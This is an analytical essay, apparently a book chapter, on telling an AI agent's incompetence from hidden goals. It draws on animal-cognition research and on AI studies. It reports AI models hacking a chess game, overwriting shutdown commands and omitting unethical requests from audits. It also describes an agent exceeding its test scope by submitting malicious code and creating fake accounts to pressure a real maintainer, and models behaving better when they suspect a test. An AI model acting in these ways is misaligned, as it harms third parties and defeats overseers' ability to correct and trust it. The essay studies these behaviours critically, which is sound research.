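According to interpretationists in philosophy, an agent has a goal if attributing that goal to it, together with suitable beliefs, makes the best sense of its behaviour. They reject the idea, which the discussion so far may seem to assume, that an agent has a true goal somewhere inside it for observers to discover. Bellot and colleagues borrow an example in this spirit from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in their heads.

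The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist view of the goals of AI systems. Shah and colleagues draw on Dennett too, since their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or feel a desire for it. Their definition also allows a model to have several goals at once if its behaviour in a given setting fits all of them.

Interpretationism makes the two-door problem less troubling. An interpreter normally has to assume that an agent is fairly sensible, because otherwise any behaviour could express any goal and talk of goals would explain nothing. This assumption rules out the perverse agent that wants the right door. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as an extra assumption, but for an interpretationist it is part of what it means to have a goal. The best interpretation of the chimpanzees is that they wanted more sweets and had trouble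 holding back, since this also explains their choices with numerals and how chimpanzees treat food in general.

A drawback of interpretationism is that some questions about goals may have no answer. If two interpretations make equally good sense of everything an agent would do, an interpretationist has to accept that neither is the true one. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science might well end with the discovery that the question of what people really want was not well defined. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to build a machine to satisfy those wants. Interpretationists also judge what makes good sense by a human standard, which may suit an AI system badly if the system is very skilled at some things and strangely poor at others.

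Interpretationists and people who look for goals inside the system may disagree about the CoinRun agents. The agents' behaviour is best interpreted as an attempt to go right, but the critic's estimates were highest at the wall. Someone who identifies the goal with what the system internally values most could say that the agents wanted to reach the wall and kept overshooting it. An interpretationist has little reason to say this, because we would expect agents with that goal to stop or turn back, and none did.

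Interpretationists can consider what an agent would do as well as what it has done. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that behave identically throughout training. One does the task as its designers intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it expects to be shut down otherwise. The two would act differently if nobody could shut them down, so an interpretationist can agree that their goals differ. But a developer who has seen only their behaviour in training has no evidence about which system she has built.

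## Testing whether an AI agent was unable or had another goal

When a language model lies, cheats or breaks a rule, its developers must judge whether it made a mistake or was pursuing a goal they didn't intend. In 2024 and 2025 a series of experiments tested for "scheming", in which an AI system pursues such a goal strategically and in secret. Scheming requires both the ability to scheme and a tendency to do it, and an experimenter can easily confuse the two, or mistake incompetence for a hidden goal.

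### Ape language and AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language projects of the 1970s, such as Project Nim. They argue that the scheming experiments were too weak to settle whether models scheme. In their view, much of the evidence was anecdotal, many studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions, nobody had specified what would count as scheming, and researchers described their results in exaggerated terms. They don't think scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

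In a well-known anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and posed as a blind person. Accounts often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI didn't publish the transcript, so outsiders can't tell what else the researcher suggested. Even an accurate anecdote is weak evidence of a tendency. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and her opponent would have to watch more of her calls to find out.

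The lack of controls matters most when researchers are trying to tell whether a model made a mistake or had another goal. In one experiment, language models played chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, and some of them cheated by changing the stored position of the pieces. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that it was hacking. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a model that is bad at chess would make unexpected moves too.

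A weak chess player wouldn't rewrite the position by accident, because that takes steps that aren't part of normal play. A weak player could make odd moves, though, so a tester needs to compare how often they occur under different conditions. The models cheated more when the experimenters told them that they couldn't win by normal play. If a model also made more odd moves after that message, an attempt to confuse Stockfish would be a reasonable explanation. If it made them just as often in ordinary games, poor play would be enough to explain them.

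In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers whenever a right one might provide dangerous information. The model complied, and the researchers warned that AI systems could sandbag, or hide their abilities from evaluators. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result also fits the much more mundane hypothesis that models follow instructions. The study shows that the model could underperform selectively, but not whether any model would do so without being told to.

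Many experiments gave a model two conflicting goals and counted one of the possible responses as scheming. For example, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, partway through, to shut themselves down, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such conflicts with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend dessert A but is given information that dessert B is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is not evidence of a special drive to survive. This control would help test claims about goals, but a model that sometimes ignores a shutdown command is a problem for its operators whatever the reason.

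Their clearest example of exaggeration comes from a study in which a model played an assistant at a fictional electric vehicle company. The model wrote favourable comments about the company on request. In a later audit, it was supposed to report any unethical requests but didn't mention this one. The researchers called the omission spontaneous deception, but the model may not have regarded the request as unethical, in which case it had nothing to hide. A tester could check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether such a request is unethical.

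A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers agreed with much of this, but replied that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the experiment. Controls matter most for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice, because a tester can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. They matter less for showing a capability, provided the behaviour is too sophisticated to arise by luck. They matter least in red-teaming, where testers try to break a model's safety training. Red-teaming tests the claim that the model always follows its developer's rules, and one violation refutes that claim, however contrived the scenario.

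The reply is logically sound, but it requires a real violation. An unexpected chess move refutes the claim that a model never hacks only if the move was a hack, and establishing that takes a control. A single counterexample also doesn't show whether the model breaks its rules in one conversation in ten or one in ten million. The reply therefore justifies a good deal of red-teaming, but it doesn't support the claims about propensity that Summerfield and colleagues mainly object to.

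The two sides disagree more sharply about words such as "believes" and "wants". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The reply accepts the comparison but argues that users nearly always meet the same character, the default assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character believes and wants. The reply seems stronger here, because nobody can tell a lie from an error without some view of what the speaker took to be true. Summerfield and colleagues themselves would call something deception only if the deceiver kept an accurate representation of the facts while misleading somebody else.

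Some safety researchers would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be so serious. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how likely we judge it to be. That seems right, and it doesn't rule out precautions, since a government can estimate a risk at 5% and still pay to guard against it.

### Checking wrong moves against a decoded map

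A model that moves away from its assigned goal may be pursuing a different one, or it may have the wrong location for the assigned one. In the grid experiments of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by reading the model's representation of its surroundings from its internal activity. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and inspect.

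The researchers drew each grid in text, with one symbol per square for a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's position. The grids measured between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model moved one square at a time, and a move was correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. Its moves were correct 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in the mazes were wrong.

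Next, the researchers recorded the model's activity after it had read the grid and before it began to reason. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates. They then applied the probe to every square to draw a map of the grid. The map was correct for roughly 70% to 76% of squares. On average, it placed the goal and the model less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls.

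They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. For example, if the goal is up and to the right in the true grid but up and to the left on the decoded map, a move to the left is wrong in the grid but correct on the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were correct on the decoded map. The figure was 37% in the mazes and 88% in grids with few walls. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

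This is a promising way to avoid inferring ability from assumed goals and goals from assumed ability, because it adds evidence about what the model represents. But the 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong moves would match the map by chance. If only one of the four directions is right in the true grid and the map recommends a single different one, a model that chose its wrong moves at random would match the map a third of the time. If the map recommended two wrong directions, as it can when the goal seems to lie diagonally, that rate would be two thirds. If the map recommended only the right direction, no wrong move could match it.

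The chance level therefore depends on the maps. It is probably higher on open floors than in mazes, because two directions are often equally good on an open floor. This may explain part of the difference between 88% and 37%. Researchers could estimate the chance level by replacing each wrong move with a random wrong move from the same square and counting the matches again.

Another check uses the opposite case, in which a move was wrong on the decoded map but right in the true grid. If the map showed what the model really took the grid to be, and the model acted on it, such moves should be rare. The published accuracies and the shares of wrong moves that the map explains give approximate figures for all four combinations:

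| The model's move was | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 89% | 66% |
| Right only in the true grid | 8.5% | 13% |
| Right only on the decoded map | 1.3% | 13% |
| Wrong on both | 1.4% | 8.5% |

On the smallest grids, moves that were right only in the true grid were more than six times as common as moves that were right only on the decoded map. Most of the map's errors there must have been the probe's errors, since the model didn't act on them. On the largest grids, the two kinds of move were about equally common. Averaged over all sizes, the model's moves were right 87% of the time in the true grid and 83% on the decoded map, so the map was a slightly worse guide than the true grid to what the model would do.

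The researchers suggest this happens because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. That fits their explanation, but each extra candidate also makes more directions count as correct, so the share of moves accounted for would rise even if the maps were poor.

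The map may also be out of date by the time the model moves, because the model reasons first and can consult the text of the grid again as it does. A probe trained on the model's activity after reasoning got about 60% of the map's squares right, compared with 75% before reasoning. A separate probe correctly predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next step.

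The researchers tested whether the decoded information affects the model's behaviour by trying to change it. They recorded the model's activity on a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place and copied it into a run on the original grid. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and copying the activity of one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it. Whatever guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread over many layers, and the single layer used for the maps may contain information that a probe can read but that doesn't steer the model by itself. Copying every layer is close to giving the model the other grid, so this result is of little help in identifying which information mattered.

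The researchers dropped a version of the task that hid distant squares because they couldn't have interpreted failures in it. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and retraced its steps. GPT-5.1, one of the leading models of late 2025, also backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. With the full grid in view, the model didn't need to explore or remember, which ruled out at least those explanations for a wrong move.

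### A key that opens nothing

The same researchers looked for competing goals by mirroring and rotating the grids and by swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant difference in the model's performance, which counts against a fixed preference for one direction, like that of the CoinRun agents that ran to the right. They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

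On grids without a door, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed over a key that the model didn't need. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes. Taking the route with the key wasn't a mistake, since it was no longer than the other, but the higher rate suggests that the key attracted the model.

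The researchers suspect that the behaviour comes from an association learned in training, since keys in games usually lead to progress. It would then be a habit triggered by seeing a key, rather than a minor goal or a mistaken belief that the key was needed. However, even for grids without a door, the instructions explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key had to come before the door, which makes a mistaken belief more plausible.

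Psychologists separate habits from goals in rats by making a reward worthless and checking whether the animal still works for it. A tester could do something similar by telling the model that the key opens nothing. If the model then ignored the key, it had probably expected to need one. If it still went for the key, the tester could move the key further away. A model with a goal of getting keys should make longer detours and find new ways around obstacles to reach them, while a habit should affect its path mainly when a key lies close to the route. The existing results don't show which explanation is right, but they limit how strong a goal of getting keys could be, because on the grids without a door 97% of the model's moves were still right and it reached the main goal in 99% of runs.

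### Replaying a real incident

The same question arose in July 2026 about an AI agent's treatment of real people. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

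During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may have sincerely mistaken them for simulations, or it may have been able to tell that they were real and been willing to target them anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, investigates which explanation is correct.

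Models working on long tasks periodically summarize their progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary from the original run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the internet was real. They then gave the model this summary and either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. Another program, with no internet access, simulated the results of every action the model attempted.

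With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make a simple lack of ability unlikely. The model's answers to the questions show that it could infer from the summary that the attack would hurt somebody, and the 22 runs in which it held back show that it could change course. Something kept it from using the first ability while it was working on the task. The chimpanzees that chose well with numerals but badly with sweets had a similar problem.

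One possible explanation for the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is that it may not have considered harm until somebody asked. Among the runs in which the various models attacked, between 11% and 57% contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Of the possible explanations, this is the closest to a performance factor, because the model had the knowledge but the task didn't prompt it to use it. But models don't always write down what influences them. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in only 20% to 30% of cases, so a model may also consider harm, or discount it, without writing about it.

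Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have reached its conclusion because it was convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its errors should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

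Järviniemi and colleagues see this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task shapes the conclusion. A one-sided error could also come from experience. A model that has encountered thousands of invented people in training and testing might assume by default that the next one is invented too, and interpret weak evidence accordingly. This would explain the bad arguments but not the runs in which the model had enough information to answer correctly and attacked anyway.

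The third possibility is that the model's answers and actions depend on different parts of its training. A model can learn to give careful answers to questions about harm without learning to act on them during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this but couldn't test it without details of how Anthropic trained the model. It would be informative to ask a model in the middle of the task whether the attack is harmful, and then let the same run continue. If it stopped after saying that the attack would hurt a real person, it had probably overlooked the harm. If it agreed that the attack was harmful and carried on, forgetfulness could not explain why it continued.

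Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Mentioning harm may itself prompt a cautious answer, so the question may account for some of the gap in the other models.

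Another weakness of the replays is that the people in them really were simulated. A model that noticed this and attacked would have been right to think that it was harming no one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that people were simulated when they were real, and other models have made similar claims during ordinary use. The advice is a sensible safety rule, but it doesn't establish what any particular model would do if it were convinced that the people were real.

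### Why harmlessness can be a null result

Järviniemi and colleagues could study a harmful act in detail because Mythos 5 had attempted one. In most such tests the model does nothing wrong, and the tester has to decide what that result shows. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model that lacks the skill to misbehave, or never notices the opportunity, will pass whatever its goals are.

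Cats can't usually open fridges, so a cat that has never taken food from one gives its owner no reason to trust it with a chicken on the table. Similarly, if a weak AI agent has never escaped its developers' control, that doesn't show whether it wants to, because an equally weak agent that wanted to escape wouldn't have managed it either.

Bayes' rule shows how little such an agent's good record is worth. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that an agent has a harmful goal, and $q$ the chance that an agent with that goal would show it during the test. Assume that an agent without the goal does no harm. Then

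$$P(\text{harmful goal} \mid \text{no harm}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and the agent is so limited that $q$ is 5%, a test in which it does no harm lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 10% to about 9.5%. If the agent could easily have acted on the goal and $q$ is 90%, the same result lowers the probability to about 1%.

Weak agents' good behaviour barely changes our opinion of their goals, but none of this is evidence that those goals are bad. We have to judge them from other evidence, such as how developers trained the agents.

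The distinction matters for official judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (goals or tendencies that conflict with what their developers intend). One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concerned the models' propensities and the safeguards around them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

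METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

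A judgement that a model is low-risk because its capabilities are limited has to be reassessed as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful goal and a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan if it has one. The risk is then 0.1%. If its successor is just as likely to have the goal but has a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk is 3%, thirty times higher. The gain in capability would matter far less if the first judgement had rested on good evidence that the model had no such goal, and that evidence also applied to its successor. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

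More capable models don't reliably behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Like the replays, these tests were simulated and ran without the safeguards that normally block such activity, so they measure what the model attempts, not how often an attack would happen in ordinary use. Astra's tendency to recognise simulations also makes its higher rate harder to interpret.

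Good behaviour becomes better evidence as agents grow stronger only while they can't tell a test from real use. A stronger agent with a harmful goal would have more chances to act on it, but it might behave well whenever it suspects a test, which makes $q$ small again for a different reason. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that developers report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She concludes that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

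Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked in the replays. Its developers may well have improved its values or judgement. But it also wrote more often than earlier Claude models that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspect this generally don't attack. They think this may partly explain its better record. Researchers can look separately at the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, although the model may still suspect one.

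## When an appeal to performance factors is justified

When an AI agent attacks a stranger's software project, its developer can say that the agent thought the people involved were simulations, and a critic can say that an agent that held back did so because it suspected a test. Psychologists can likewise nearly always suggest that an animal or child failed out of confusion, distraction or lack of interest. The main objection to the distinction between competence and performance is that if someone can blame every failure on a performance factor, nobody can refute a claim of competence.

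### The Duhem-Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction $O$ follows from a hypothesis $H$ only together with background assumptions $A$, for example that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false:

$$(H \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so if not } O\text{, then not } H \text{ or not } A$$

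In a false-belief test, $H$ might be that three-year-olds understand false beliefs. $A$ would include the assumptions that the children follow the story, understand the question and want to answer it. We can't tell from a wrong answer whether $H$ or one of these assumptions is false.

Scientists in every field sometimes save a hypothesis by giving up an assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the extra planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without one. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally respectable both times because other astronomers could test his proposal by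 looking for the planet.

Critics of Chomsky thought linguists were less careful in using the distinction between competence and performance. William Labov complained in 1971 that its main purpose was to let linguists leave out data they found inconvenient. On his account, they counted a speaker's judgement as evidence of competence if it fitted the theory and attributed it to performance otherwise.

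Chomsky's defenders can reply that idealisation is normal in science. Physicists describe motion without friction, but they also study friction and can predict how much it will slow things down. The memory explanation of nested sentences also makes testable predictions, for example that people with better memories should cope with more nesting. Labov's complaint is fair against a linguist who dismisses an awkward judgement as a performance error without proposing a cause, but that is an objection to misusing the distinction between competence and performance.

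### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail used performance factors to defend the hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. Two critics called this hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". If a monkey solved a problem and a goldfish didn't, the difference might lie in their senses, their movements or how much they wanted the reward, which Macphail called "contextual variables". Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) explain in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that he made an exception for humans because he thought only they had a special capacity for language.

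Macphail himself recognised that nobody can rule out every contextual variable, because there is no finite list of them. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, has some sympathy for Macphail's hypothesis but accepts that it may be impossible to disprove.

Macphail also called his claim a "null hypothesis", which suggests that it should stand until somebody refutes it. In statistics, researchers have to reject a null hypothesis before they can claim an effect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this special status comes from the way statistical tests work, and doesn't apply to a theory just because it is called "null". The claim that goldfish are as intelligent as monkeys needs evidence as much as the claim that they are not.

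His approach did lead to useful experiments. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and has to choose the circle over a vertical line. Experimenters then switch to new pictures, such as a red one and a green one, to find out whether the animal has learned the general rule. Monkeys apply the rule to new pictures, but early studies found little good evidence that pigeons do.

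*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes two changes that helped the pigeons. One group of researchers varied how many times a bird had to peck the sample before choosing. Birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times applied the rule to new pictures, while those that pecked it once or not at all did not. Other researchers then found that 20 pecks weren't enough for birds trained with two pictures, rather than the three the first group had used. Two pictures allow only 4 arrangements, which a bird could memorise, but three allow 12. When they trained new birds with three pictures and 20 pecks, the birds did about as well as monkeys.

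Colombo and Scarf conclude that animals differ in how much experimenters have to adjust the conditions for them, but not in which abilities they have. They thereby give up part of Macphail's claim. Monkeys learned the rule with only two pictures and one response to the sample. If pigeons need much more help to learn the same rule, that is also a difference between the species.

Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* that if performance factors cause all the differences in scores, as the hypothesis claims, distantly related animals should differ most. Closely related animals tend to have similar senses, so it should be easier to give them equivalent tests. Yet apes, parrots and members of the crow family can all work out where an object went when it moved inside a container, while lemurs and several other mammals fail. These mammals succeed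 when they can see the object move, so Bastos and Taylor doubt that the test conditions explain the failures.

The easier task leaves out one of the demands, though, because the animal isn't shown an empty container, which distracted dogs in earlier tests. Another of their examples is more convincing. Members of the crow family that store food do better than those that don't on a test of spatial memory, but about equally well on a similar test with colours. If the species that don't store food were poorly motivated or had trouble with the apparatus, they should have done worse on both tests.

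### Varying the suspected factor

It is hard to say what it would mean for a rat and a fish to be equally hungry, or how many worms a goldfish would value as much as a rat values a food pellet. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, therefore recommended varying such conditions systematically instead of trying to make them equal.

For example, rats that found food on only half of their runs usually keep running longer after the food stops than rats that found it every time. In one experiment, however, African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, persisted longer if they had received food every time. A difference in hunger between the rats and the fish is unlikely to explain this, because the experimenters tested one set of fish when they were moderately hungry and another when they were much hungrier, and found the same pattern in both.

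The method requires many experiments because factors can also act in combination. Ten factors with three levels each give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. Researchers can test only a few and may miss the one that matters. Bitterman thought they could save some work by considering related species. If an effect is missing in both goldfish and pigeons after thorough testing, researchers need less evidence to conclude that turtles lack it too.

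An exception to a reported failure can take years to appear. In 1965 Bitterman discussed the failure of fish to improve at a task in which the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two choices earns food. By 1975 he could report that goldfish did improve if they had to strike a white target before each choice. Most other vertebrates improve without such help, so the finding changed how the difference should be described but did not remove it.

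Varying conditions can also reveal a factor that the failure alone wouldn't suggest. Rats switched from a better food to a poorer one work less hard than rats that have only had the poorer food. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 responded just as quickly as before, which suggests that they hadn't learned what to expect. But rats on a tranquilliser also responded as before when their reward was reduced, although they could distinguish large rewards from small ones. The goldfish may therefore have expected 40 worms but not been upset to get 4. Bitterman left this question open and proposed a separate test of whether goldfish learn about rewards.

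### Null results and cognitive limits

Howard and Barron (2024), in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that finding out what animals can't do is as important as finding out what they can. They blame three problems for the lack of such research: it is unclear how to confidently infer a limit from a negative result, a flaw in the experiment may have caused the failure, and journals prefer positive, exciting findings. This last preference also distorts claims of competence. If twenty laboratories test for an ability that a species lacks, and only the one that succeeds by chance publishes, readers will see evidence of the ability and none of the failures.

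Even when researchers publish a negative result, they often overstate it. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined more than 200 articles that based negative claims on statistically non-significant results. A result is non-significant when the data are not unusual enough to rule out chance by the usual standard, which doesn't show that there is no effect. Yet 84% of the titles that mentioned such a result, 64% of the abstracts and 41% of the results sections reported it as "no effect". Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed how large the effect might be. Some authors may have used "no effect" as shorthand, but a reader who sees only the title can't know that.

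The results were also consistent with studies too small to detect the effects that researchers care about. Suppose that 70% of the animals in a species would choose the right container, compared with 50% for guessing. If an experimenter tests twelve animals once each, at least ten have to choose correctly for a significant result, and about three out of four such experiments would miss the ability. With 100 animals, only about one in fifty would miss it.

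Bastos and Taylor recommend first giving animals a simple baseline task with the same practical demands as the test. An animal that passes the baseline and then fails the test is more likely to lack the ability. They also recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an ability is absent from a lack of evidence either way. Neither suggestion fully answers Macphail, because a baseline covers only the demands that the experimenter thought to include, but together they can make it much less plausible that a particular performance factor explains the failure.

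### Slips and systematic errors

In the 1970s Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists reported that people make predictable mistakes in logic and probability. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued that such experiments could never show that ordinary people are irrational. He thought the standards of good reasoning come from people's own considered intuitions, so normal adults must be competent by those standards. Any apparent mistake had to come from a slip, a gap in education, or a psychologist applying the wrong standard. Kahneman joked that people who argued this way recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

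The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested part of this defence. They reasoned that if mistakes are momentary slips, people who make many on one test should be no more likely than others to make many on a different test. Hitchcock (2000) describes how they gave the same people four kinds of reasoning problem. Scores on every pair correlated modestly, except for the pair of statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. Stanovich and West concluded that the mistakes were not all random.

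A correlation between test scores does not quite rule out slips, because some people may be more careless than others. Suppose half the subjects slip at random on 10% of questions and the other half on 25%. On two tests of ten questions each, their scores would correlate at about 0.29. Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 across a wider set of tests, so differences in carelessness could produce correlations of roughly that size.

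The wrong answers are better evidence. One of the problems uses four cards that show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choices are A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the A, often together with the 3, and leave out the 7. Random slips would not lead most people to the same mistake.

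A systematic error can come from a performance factor. Stanovich and West distinguished momentary slips from lasting limits on memory and processing, which can cause the same mistake every time. They found signs of such limits on several problems, where people with higher scores on general aptitude tests did better. Similarly, most English speakers get lost at the same point in a doubly nested sentence, and chimpanzees that wanted more sweets pointed to the wrong dish far more often than chance. A tester can therefore use systematic errors to rule out a momentary slip, but not a lasting performance limit.

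### Bias and variance in AI models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied a similar contrast to AI models. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while one that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in different ways. They usually gave a model each problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

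Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the tasks included science questions and programming. The models were more incoherent on problems where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder problems usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong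 goal.

RobertM (2026) soon objected, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that "incoherence" in this technical sense differs from the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion.

A simple calculation supports the first objection. Suppose that a model has two possible actions and takes the wrong one in a fraction $q$ of its runs. If we measure squared error, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues used, then

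$$\text{bias}^2 = 2q^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{incoherence} = 1 - q$$

A model that deliberately sabotages its task in one run in ten, in exactly the same way each time, would have an incoherence of 90%. A model with high incoherence can therefore still have a harmful goal that it acts on only occasionally. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

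High bias doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal either, since a model that always misreads a long number in the same way will keep giving the same wrong sum. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. A lasting limit on ability and a goal that differs from the training objective would both contribute to the first, so this division doesn't distinguish between them.

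The method is more useful for testing whether errors are slips. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. A model's failures were probably random if they disappear when a tester combines many attempts, but if they remain, the tester has to look for a lasting cause.

### Conditions for accepting an excuse

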